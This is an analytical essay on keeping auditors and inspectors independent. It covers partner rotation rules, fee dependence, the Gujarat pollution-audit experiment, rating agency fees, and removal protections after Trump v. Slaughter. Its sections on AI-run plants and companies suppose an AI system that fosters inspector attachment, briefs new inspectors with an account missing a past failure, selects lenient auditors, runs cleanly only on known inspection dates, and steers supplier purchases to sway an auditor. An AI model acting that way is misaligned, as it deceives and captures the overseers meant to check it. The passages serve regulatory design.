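In the United States, section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits the lead partner on a listed company's audit, and the partner who reviews the lead's work, to five years in a row. SEC rules then bar both from that audit for five years. Other partners with a significant role in the audit may stay for seven years, and the SEC exempts certain small firms. The older professional rule, which Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) trace to the 1970s in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, allowed up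 to seven years followed by a two-year break.

A partner's years with a client still count toward the limit if the partner changes audit firms and keeps the client. According to an SEC staff answer reproduced in PwC (2003), a partner who audits a company for three years and then takes it to another audit firm has only two years left, because the relationship with the client has continued.

The European Union also requires rotation of the audit firm. Its Regulation 537/2014 applies to public-interest entities, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. An audit firm may serve such a client for at most ten years, according to the current text in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*. A member state may set a shorter limit or allow a longer one. Guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, give the maximum as 20 years if the company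 holds a public tender and 24 if it appoints more than one auditor at the same time. In exceptional cases the national authority can add up to two more years, according to the copy of the article in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. The firm and its network then may not audit that client for four years.

The partners in charge of an audit must leave it after seven years and stay off it for three (Accountancy Europe, 2022). A firm with a 24-year term would therefore need at least two partners who alternate, or four if none returns. The United States doesn't limit how long a firm can audit the same client, as long as the firm changes the partners.

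The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they work among the staff every day. It has generally limited them to seven years at one site. Inspectors probably see more of the people they check than audit partners do, so closeness alone would justify a shorter limit than the auditor's five years. Their limit may be longer because moving an inspector's household is expensive and a newcomer needs time to learn a reactor.

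Rules about relatives assume that a close bond exists from the start, so they apply regardless of how long the relationship has lasted. Under the SEC's independence rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an audit firm is not independent if the firm, a person in it whom the rule covers, or that person's immediate family member has a direct investment in the client. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000) also addressed relatives who work for the client. Section 208 of title 18 treats the financial interests of a federal official's spouse or minor child as the official's own.

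The US rules on auditor independence may change. In June 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that staff were reviewing the rules as a whole, but he denied any plan to weaken them (Ho 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). He gave AI and private equity investment in audit firms as reasons for the review, and said that members of one company's audit committee had complained that the rules left them no choice of auditor. The first step is to update the staff's published answers to common questions, the kind of guidance under which a partner's years with a client still count after the partner moves to a new firm.

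### What happens to audits when the partner changes

Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied rotation using confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms. The records listed each audit partner's name and hours worked. The sample covered 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014, or about 17,900 yearly audits. It included 3,852 partner changes, about 62% of them mandatory.

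If closeness made partners lenient, audits should get worse as the fifth year approaches and improve when a new partner arrives. Gipper and colleagues looked for this pattern in several measures, including later corrections to the accounts, problems inspectors found in the audits, and discretionary accruals. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on management's judgment and that the company's ordinary business does not explain, so they tend to be larger when managers have overstated profit.

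On average, they found no decline in audit quality over the five years. Their tests could have detected a yearly change in discretionary accruals as small as 0.09% of a company's assets. The abstract of the published version, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, reports the same overall result.

Two findings point toward some benefit from rotation. Companies announced more corrections of past accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived, which could mean that the new partners found old mistakes. In the audit firms' own inspections, the share of audits with major problems rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each year a partner stayed, compared with an average of 8.8%. The second result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers advise caution about it.

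Evidence from China is more favorable to rotation. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used confidential data on audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor has a company make before it publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year. Departing partners have known the client longest in that last year, but they likely work more carefully because they know a successor will soon see what they missed.

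The two studies measured different things. An adjustment shows the auditor overruling the company in private, while most of the American measures show what remained wrong after the audit. A new partner could demand more small corrections without visibly changing the published accounts. The setting may also matter, as Gipper and colleagues suggest that lawsuits, inspections and the five-year limit itself already keep US partners careful.

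Statistical method may explain part of the disagreement with other studies. In the simplest American comparison, discretionary accruals fell as partners stayed longer, which would suggest that familiarity improves audits. The effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for each client's risk and other differences between companies. In studies with fewer controls, differences between clients could look like an effect of tenure.

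#### The cost of starting again

A new audit partner has to learn the client's business. Gipper and colleagues found that total audit hours rose after a rotation and then declined over the partner's term, while fees dropped in the first year and recovered later. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* found that fees were significantly higher just after mandatory rotation and that audit reports took significantly longer to appear. The studies therefore disagree about whether the client or the audit firm pays for the learning. Gipper and colleagues also found that first-year fees were relatively lower in markets where audit firms competed more strongly, so the client's bargaining power may decide who pays.

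Losing more of the team can reduce quality too. In the American sample, companies changed audit firms 431 times. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to report a deficiency in the new firm's first year, and the researchers think unfamiliarity with the client is a likely cause. Companies that change auditors may already be in trouble, so the change may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the EU's approach, which forces companies to change audit firms.

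Audit firms ease partner rotation by letting the next partner work alongside the current one before the handover, which is called shadowing. This preserves knowledge but can pass on the old partner's assumptions. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, lists shadowing and audit firms' standardized methods among the things that could prevent a new partner from seeing a client afresh. CUHK Business School raises a similar doubt about China, where outgoing and incoming auditors often have close connections. The rest of the team can also stay, and in the median US audit the lead partner worked 293 hours, about 4.5% of the total.

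This evidence doesn't show that nine years at one plant are harmless. The American partners had to leave after five years, so the data don't cover a sixth or ninth year. Audit partners also work in teams, and outside inspectors check their work, whereas the plant inspector may be the only person who examines the valve.

### When the other party is a system

Rotation assumes that closeness builds slowly, forms between two people and ends when one of them leaves. This is roughly true of the inspector and the plant manager. Suppose the owner replaces the manager with an AI system that runs the plant, answers the inspector's questions and schedules her visits.

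#### Closeness within weeks

Sympathy can develop quickly even between people. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who felt "corrupted, a little" after one friendly meeting with US Treasury officials. The plant's system would have far more contact with the inspector. It could answer her at any hour, remember every conversation and adapt its manner to her.

Two controlled trials with 3,532 people in total suggest that people can grow attached to AI systems within a month (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet showed growing signs of attachment to them. Moderate versions produced more attachment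 than extreme ones.

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so lonely people may have used it more.

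Both trials studied ordinary users, not inspectors. The participants had no duty to doubt what the system told them, and neither trial tested whether attachment would make them hide the system's mistakes. The trials suggest that a limit of five or seven years could be far too long to stop attachment from forming, but they can't show whether attachment would change an inspection report.

#### A relationship with more than one site

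When an agency rotates the inspector to another plant, she would normally meet a different manager. But if the same owner uses the same system there, the system can greet her by name and continue where they left off. Even a plant with a different owner might have bought the system from the same supplier. Under the tenure rule, the second plant would count as a fresh start, although she would be dealing with the system she had already learned to trust.

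An agency could deal with this by following the SEC staff's answer about the partner who changed firms. Staff counted the partner's earlier years because the relationship had continued despite the move. An agency could likewise count an inspector's years with a particular system, whichever plant it runs. The agency would then have to decide when an updated system becomes a new one, a question that doesn't arise with human managers.

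#### What stays behind

When an inspector is rotated out, her successor arrives without her habits or friendships. But the plant's AI system can keep a record of every question each inspector has asked, which explanations satisfied them, and which parts of the plant they never visited, so rotation would remove familiarity only on the inspector's side. Human organizations also keep files on their inspectors, but much of what a manager knows about an inspector is lost when the manager leaves.

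A new overseer also needs someone to explain the operation. A new audit partner can learn from the outgoing partner and a team that already knows the client, but an inspector who arrives alone at a plant with few human workers may have to learn about it from the system she is supposed to check.

The reporting model shows how this could defeat the purpose of rotation. The numbers are again invented, with B at 100. The veteran's L is 30 because she is reluctant to hurt the manager, and her C is 20, so she reports the valve if m is above 0.5. She remembers that the same valve stuck six years ago, which puts her m at 0.6, and she reports it. Her successor has no such reluctance, so her L is zero. Her C is 40 because she must piece together the valve's history. She would therefore report the valve at any m above 0.4, a lower threshold than the veteran's. But her m is 0.3 because she has read only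 the system's account of the valve, which leaves out the earlier failure, so she doesn't report it.

The agency can prevent this by keeping its own history of the plant and giving it to the newcomer before the system briefs her. A period of shadowing would also help, provided the old inspector hands over her unanswered questions along with her conclusions.

#### Whether people bond less with software

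There is good reason to think software would make familiarity less of a problem. The inspector's reluctance depended on the manager's bonus and his feelings. A software system has no bonus to lose, and she will not meet it outside work. Much of what Kwak describes also depends on contact between people, who care what colleagues think of them and admire those who are richer or more successful. A plant that replaces its manager with software might therefore reduce L substantially, even if the tenure rules stay the same.

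The rules on relatives would also become less useful, because a company with almost no employees can't employ many of an auditor's relatives. Those relatives could still own its shares.

This argument is stronger for reluctance than for trust. The inspector can feel nothing for a system and still stop checking its answers. If she has tested 200 of its statements about the plant and found them all correct, she can reasonably spend less time on the next. But she can infer little from its record on pump temperatures and delivery dates about how it will answer a question when the answer could shut down the plant. She would learn more by randomly checking statements that matter to production, and she could do this as well in her ninth year as in her first.

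## Fees paid by the overseen

The inspector at the chemical plant works for an agency that charges for each inspection, and the plant's owner pays it more than anyone else does. But the owner can't replace the agency with a more lenient one. A company can usually replace its auditor, so the fee it pays is a stronger means of influence than the plant owner's.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. A strict report would raise the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%. The report's expected cost to the firm is therefore 30% of $1 million, or $300,000, which is part of L in the reporting model. The auditor can calculate this itself, so the client doesn't need to make a threat.

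The client has three sources of influence over the auditor. The size of the fee determines how much the auditor could lose. Because the client chooses the auditor, an unfavorable report is likely to lead to that loss. A fee paid regardless of the findings would give the auditor no reason to be lenient. If the client also buys other services from the auditor, such as tax advice, it can cut those without the attention that dismissing an auditor can attract.

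Rule-makers know that auditors have a conflict of interest when the clients they audit pay them, but they mostly leave the arrangement in place. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes an ethics code for the profession worldwide. Under its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), any fee that an audit client negotiates and pays creates a "self-interest threat" to independence, but the code accepts the practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) also mentions the conflict that can arise when "the auditee selects and pays the auditor", and it limits the fees but still allows auditees to pay them.

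### Limits on services, choice and size

In the United States, section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, bars a firm that audits a listed company from also keeping its books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit or performing management functions. Tax work and other services outside the banned list need advance approval from the audit committee of the company's board. The law waives advance approval for small services that the company did not at first recognize as non-audit work, if they come to no more than 5% of what it pays the auditor that year.

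Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the audit committee responsible for appointing the auditor, setting its pay and overseeing its work. The committee's members must be independent directors who accept no consulting fees from the company. But the company must still pay the auditor whatever the committee sets, so the auditor's income comes from the organization it checks.

The EU regulation also bans many non-audit services and caps the fees for those it permits. Once an auditor has sold permitted services to a client for three years in a row, the fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those years. The regulation and the ethics code both ban audit fees that depend on the result. Both also impose duties when a public-interest entity, such as a listed company, provides more than 15% of an audit firm's income.

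A hypothetical audit firm earns $10 million a year, and one listed client pays it $1.2 million for the audit and $700,000 for permitted advice. The advice fee is within the EU's 70% limit, which is $840,000 here. But the client's total of $1.9 million is 19% of the firm's income, so the dependence rules apply.

| Years in a row above 15% | International ethics code | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
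| One | The firm tells the client's board or audit committee | No duty |
| Two | An accountant from outside the firm reviews the audit before the firm gives its opinion; if a review would not be enough, the firm must leave | No duty |
| Three | Outside review again | The firm tells the audit committee, which considers an outside review |
| Four | Outside review again | The audit committee decides whether the firm may stay, for two more years at most |
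| Five | The firm leaves after its fifth opinion, unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying serves the public interest | The same two-year limit applies |

The firm can avoid all this if it stops advising the client, which reduces the client's share to 13%, or if it wins about $2.7 million of other business. But offending the client would still cost the firm $1.2 million a year if it had given up the advisory work, and $1.9 million if it had won the other business instead. If the client were not a public-interest entity, the code would require an outside review only after five years above 30%, and the firm would have to leave only if a review were not enough.

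A client's share of the whole firm's income can also hide how much one person depends on that client. At a firm that earns $500 million a year, the same client would provide less than 0.4% of income. But a partner whose clients bring in $4 million would get nearly half of that from this client. The ethics code also treats this dependence as a threat, but it sets no percentage for a partner or an office.

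### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' fees comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the auditors. Plants there with high pollution potential must hire and pay an auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator each year. Some insulation rules were already in place. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

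Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. Their study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for two years. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system, which had four parts, and left the other 240 under the old one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
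- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

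Near the end, the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit. In the re-checks, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

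The new system reduced these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Under it, 39% of the particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

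The worst polluters made almost all of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This is probably because accurate audits gave only the worst polluters much to fear from the regulator. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

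#### Why the parts may need each other

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts work together. If auditors earned more but nobody re-checked them, they could keep the extra money and still accept side payments. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still win them business.

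Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect. Auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution when the bonus began, while reports under the old system barely changed. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so another change at the start of the second year could explain the increase.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results could weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

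They also knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hires the auditor. The EU regulation describes a partial exception. In some member states, the law requires savings banks and cooperatives to use the audit association they belong to as their auditor.

### When the payer changes

Credit rating agencies provide a historical test of whether it matters who pays the overseer. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterward they rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared.

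Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's rules out a general improvement in bonds as the cause. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that the conflict of interest was responsible. But the comparison can't establish which agency's ratings were more accurate, so S&P may have been too strict before 1974.

Charging investors instead may only change the direction of the bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) reports that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some of its customers may have wanted this, since a good rating lets them hold a risky bond with less capital behind it. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that ratings paid for by issuers are less biased than the alternatives. Egan-Jones's customers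 could switch agencies if they disliked its ratings, whereas in Gujarat neither the plants nor anyone else with a stake in the report chose the auditors.

Many bank supervisors also get their funding from the banks they supervise. *Who pays for banking supervision?* examined 90 supervisors and found that central banks were more likely to use public funds, while separate financial authorities were more likely to charge the banks a levy. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) used banking to study how funding relates to a regulator's incentives. A levy should have less influence than an auditor's fee if the bank can't choose its supervisor. But US banks have some choice, because they can change their main supervisor by switching between a state and a federal charter.

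This kind of choice could make supervisors lenient, but the effect is hard to isolate. In *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, Seru studied US banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors' wish to keep fee-paying banks could explain some of the difference, but so could their concern for the local economy or their smaller resources.

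### Fees from an AI-run company

Judged by the four questions, fee rules depend little on a human influencer. The payer can be any company, and the payment is money or something else with a price. The overseer only has to want income, as every audit firm does. Most of the duties also fall on the auditor, who must refuse a banned service or give up an audit whatever the client intended. An AI-run company could therefore use fees much as a human-run one does, and most of the rules would apply to it unchanged. Fees could still influence the audit if software replaced the auditor's staff, since a firm would still collect them.

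Section 301 is more vulnerable because it relies on independent directors to choose the auditor in place of managers, who might prefer a lenient one. In an AI-run company, the directors may ask the company's AI system to compare the bids and rate last year's audit. If they simply approve its recommendation, the system that runs the company has also picked the auditor. The EU regulation has a similar weakness because it lets the audit committee decide whether an auditor that depends on the company's fees may stay.

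An AI system might also be better than a human finance chief at finding a lenient auditor. A finance chief hears about auditors' reputations from colleagues, but a system could estimate each firm's leniency from thousands of published reports and hire the most lenient one without asking for a favor. This is conjecture, but the system would need only public records and the ordinary freedom to choose an auditor.

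Pooled payment with random assignment would still block this. A plant gains nothing from knowing which auditors are lenient if it can't choose one, and it can't use a flat fee from a pool to reward a mild report. But re-checks would become more important. The plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance and could have run more cleanly on those days. Software that controls a plant's boilers could do this precisely, so the agency would have to keep re-check dates out of any system the plant could read.

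A permanent pool would also need a permanent source of money. If the agency collected a compulsory levy from all plants, the plants could still lobby to reduce it, but none could withhold its share to punish a particular auditor.

### Payments a threshold may not count

A fee threshold works only if the auditor counts everything of value that the client provides. Under IESBA's staff guidance on its ethics code, *Revised Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2022), firms must consider any type of payment for their services, "including any payment-in-kind", and use professional judgment to decide the amount. The guidance doesn't discuss AI companies, so applying it to the cases below is an inference.

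**Computing credits** are prepaid rights to use a company's computers, and they matter most to overseers who need a lot of computing, such as evaluators of AI models. Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year in cash, including $1 million from an AI company that also pays it in credits with a list price of $1 million. If the auditor counts the credits at list price, the client provides 18% of its income and the 15% rule applies. If it counts only the $200,000 that the computing cost the client, the share is under 12% and the rule doesn't apply.

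**Free software and data** are harder to count because the client may not be giving them in return for any service. An auditor that has built its working methods around a client's AI model could face months of disruption if the client withdrew it. Another auditor might use a client's records to develop software that it sells to other companies. Both auditors could lose something that doesn't appear on any invoice if they were strict with the client.

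**Donations through third parties** can also stay out of the total. The staff guidance counts fees from the client and its related entities. If the client gives money to a foundation it doesn't control, and the foundation pays for the auditor's research, the grant would probably not count.

If an AI-run company persuaded 40 of its suppliers to each buy $25,000 of training a year from its auditor, the auditor would gain $1 million a year, although no supplier would provide even 1% of the auditor's income. A human purchasing department would struggle to arrange this quietly, because people at all 40 suppliers would know about it. AI systems that negotiate thousands of contracts could do it more easily. The purchases would influence the auditor only if it could tell who was behind them, and in that case a regulator with access to the same sales records might notice the pattern too.

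### One AI system behind many clients

Neither the EU regulation nor the ethics code mentions AI systems, so the following is also an inference about how their thresholds would work when many clients use the same system. Suppose an audit firm has 25 listed clients, each of which provides 4% of its income. Each client is well below the 15% threshold, but if ten of them rely on the same AI system to choose their auditors, 40% of the firm's income depends on how that system rates the firm. If the system rated the firm as needlessly strict, ten companies could start looking for a new auditor in the same year without having discussed it.

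The ethics code adds together the fees of companies connected by ownership or control, but shared software doesn't make two companies related. The closest provision covers third parties who refer clients to an audit firm. According to the staff guidance, a referrer may be significant if the clients they refer together provide a large proportion of the firm's fees. An AI system that recommends auditors plays a similar role. But under the code, referrals are only a factor for the audit firm to consider, and no percentage of fees from referred clients triggers a review or forces the firm to resign.

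*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied two shareholders that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which those shareholders had important investments more favorably than S&P did. Adding up each company's fees would not have revealed this connection, because it ran through the agency's owners. The finding supports the idea that an overseer may favor a group of companies with a common interest behind them, but it can't show that sharing an AI system would create such an interest.

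Software may have a weaker effect because each company can give the system different instructions and human directors can reject its advice. A company that needs to borrow may also want a strict auditor whom lenders trust. The risk is greater if most companies keep the supplier's default settings, because a single update could change what all ten clients look for in an auditor.

A regulator could require companies to disclose which system helped choose their auditor, and then count together the fees from all clients of that system. The audit firm in the example would have to report a share of 40%. But if a few systems advised most large companies, nearly every large audit firm would exceed the threshold, and a rule that forced them all to leave would only make them swap clients. Random assignment avoids this problem because no client's system chooses the auditor.

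## Control over budgets and removal

The owner of the chemical plant can't dismiss the inspector or cut her agency's budget, but it can complain to the people who can. Companies usually apply this kind of pressure through the legislature that funds the overseer or the official who appoints its head. The rules against it restrict the legislature and the official but leave the company free to complain. In the United States, the strongest of these rules no longer protects the heads of most federal regulators, because the Supreme Court ruled against it in June 2026.

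### From a complaint to a cautious agency

Suppose the inspector reports the valve and the plant closes for three weeks. The plant employs 600 people in a district whose legislator sits on the committee that sets the agency's budget. The owner calls the legislator and complains that the agency shuts down factories over trifles.

The committee could cut the agency's budget. If the agency has 100 inspectors who each make 20 visits a year and has to lay off 25 of them, it makes 500 fewer visits a year. Some stuck valves then go unnoticed, even though no inspector has become more lenient. The remaining inspectors also have less time to write up a fault and defend the finding, which raises C in the reporting model.

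Or the legislator could ask the minister to replace the agency's head. The new head moves the inspector to a desk job and requires a supervisor's signature on every shutdown. Inspectors at other plants notice what happened to her. If each now has 30 to lose by ordering a shutdown, their L rises from zero to 30. With B at 100 and C at 20, they report a fault only when m is above 0.5, instead of 0.2, so one dismissal can also benefit plants whose owners never complained.

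The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, faced budget pressure in public after it proposed in 1978 to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies objected to Congress. In 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which closed it briefly, and passed a law that stopped it from restricting such advertising as unfair. Legislators can nearly always give a respectable reason for cutting a budget, and sometimes that reason is the real one. In this case, members of Congress may simply have thought the proposal was a bad one.

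B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman compared the two kinds of pressure in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991). They followed the output of seven US agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations and looked for shifts after political events such as a budget change or a new appointment. All seven responded. Appointments had the most influence, and budget changes had less. The Reagan administration changed budgets, leaders and policies within a short period, so it is hard to separate their effects completely. The study also did not measure whether companies had prompted the politicians to act.

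### Rules on money and tenure

No rule can forbid every budget cut or dismissal, since some agencies waste money and some officials do their jobs badly. The usual rules make it harder to use budget cuts or dismissals as punishment.

| Rule | What it makes harder | What the government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Funding by a levy on the industry | Cutting the budget in a yearly vote | Change the law that sets the levy |
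| Multi-year grant | Cutting the budget soon after an unwelcome report | Wait for the grant to end, or pass a law to withdraw it |
| Fixed term | Replacing the head whenever the government changes | Refuse to reappoint the head |
| For-cause protection | Dismissing the head over a disagreement | Dismiss the head for a stated fault |
| Notice to the legislature | Dismissing the head before anyone can object | Give notice and then dismiss the head |

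A levy brings the same problems as funding regulators through fees, though a compulsory levy gives no single company much power. A legislature can also cut a budget that only an ordinary law protects. In 2010 Congress let the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, without a yearly vote, up to 12% of a fixed measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses. Congress lowered that limit to 6.5% in 2025.

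#### When the government inspects itself

A private company has to persuade someone else to act against its overseer, but a government body under inspection may be able to do so itself. If the minister's own department ran the chemical plant, the person who wanted the plant to keep running could also transfer the inspector.

US inspectors general audit and investigate federal departments from inside. The president appoints many of them, as well as the heads of the departments they investigate. By law, an inspector general who thinks their office's proposed budget is too small to do the job can have that objection passed on to Congress. The president must also give Congress 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons, before removing an inspector general.

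In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. Notice gives a legislature time to object, so it protects an overseer only if enough legislators want to use that time.

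### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump also dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for the same agency. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six justices ruled against her and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

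Chief Justice Roberts reasoned in the majority opinion that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president. Officials who use that power act for the president, so the president must be able to remove them. He argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789 and that the Court confirmed it in *Myers v. United States* (1926). The Court had made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor* because it regarded the FTC as exercising no executive power. Roberts rejected that description for an agency that enforces some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions of dollars.

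The majority also argued that an agency protected from the president is still subject to politics. The protection tends to increase the influence of Congress, and voters can no longer tell whom to blame. A for-cause rule therefore protects an overseer from only one of the third parties a company might complain to.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the president. Congress has created commissions with this protection since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents have accepted it. She also argued that an agency's other safeguards depend on protection from removal. Without it, a president can evade a rule that gives both parties seats by dismissing every commissioner from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. The dissent quoted the 1935 decision, which held that an official who serves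 at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

Neither opinion includes a measure of how much influence companies have over protected and unprotected agencies. The history of the 1935 case supports part of each side's argument. According to a historian whom Justice Gorsuch cited in a separate opinion, William Humphrey, the commissioner President Roosevelt dismissed, had close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. For-cause protection keeps strict overseers in office, but it also keeps those who sympathize with the industry.

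Gorsuch agreed with the result but warned that a company out of favor with the White House could now face several agencies acting together. It also follows, though Gorsuch did not say so, that a company the White House favors has to persuade only one office to restrain all those agencies.

#### Which overseers the ruling reaches

The dissent lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies likely to lose their protection. Some other agencies already had weaker protection. As Gorsuch noted, no statute protects the SEC's commissioners from removal, although presidents and courts had generally treated them as protected.

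The majority did not decide whether members of bodies that hold no executive power can be protected from dismissal. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it in its own work. Congress may therefore still be able to protect an overseer that only investigates and reports. In the valve case, it could have a protected body publish the finding and leave the decision to close the plant to an official whom the president can dismiss. That official could ignore the finding, but the public would know about it. Courts have not decided whether a body like the Chemical Safety Board, which issues no penalties, would qualify for protection.

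The inspector is a civil servant, not the head of an agency. The law firm Jones Day (2026) concluded that the ruling does not directly address civil servants but invites arguments that the president may dismiss them too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority used exceptionally broad language and mentioned no exception for civil-service protections. Gorsuch described an older method that presidents can also use. The civil-service laws exclude some policymaking jobs, and a president can classify more jobs as policymaking.

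### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. The Fed's seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency posted a letter accusing one governor, Lisa Cook, of mortgage fraud. The agency head claimed that in 2021, before she joined the board, Cook had listed two homes at once as her main residence. Less than 30 minutes later, Trump called on her to resign, and within the week he announced that he had dismissed her. Cook denies the accusation.

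In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The Court, in an opinion by Roberts, held that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional because the Federal Reserve continues a tradition of independent central banks that began in the country's first years. The First and Second Banks of the United States also operated outside the president's control. The Court added that Congress could not necessarily give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. So Congress probably can't protect a safety inspectorate by placing it inside the central bank.

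The opinion also explained what for-cause protection requires where it survives:

- Courts may review whether a cause exists.
- The threshold is substantial. It depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the official's duties.
- The official must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so.
- A court may keep the official in office during the lawsuit.

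Roberts reasoned that without such limits any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and that this possibility would influence a governor deciding "what to say and how to vote". A dismissal causes the same caution across an agency, but here the Court inferred the effect without relying on a study.

The Court decided only that Trump had not given Cook notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the accusation was true or serious enough. The White House has since tried to supply the missing procedure. In October it created a committee to recommend whether there is cause to dismiss her, according to *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026). No prosecutor had filed charges. Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", and in November she refused to appear before it, according to *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses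 to participate in White House hearing* (ABC News, 2026). The administration has set the hearing for December 14.

A hearing gives an official a chance to correct a false record, but it protects her less if the people who want her removed also choose the committee. The courts can still review the committee's findings, so the substantial threshold may matter more than the hearing.

### Protection in the European Union

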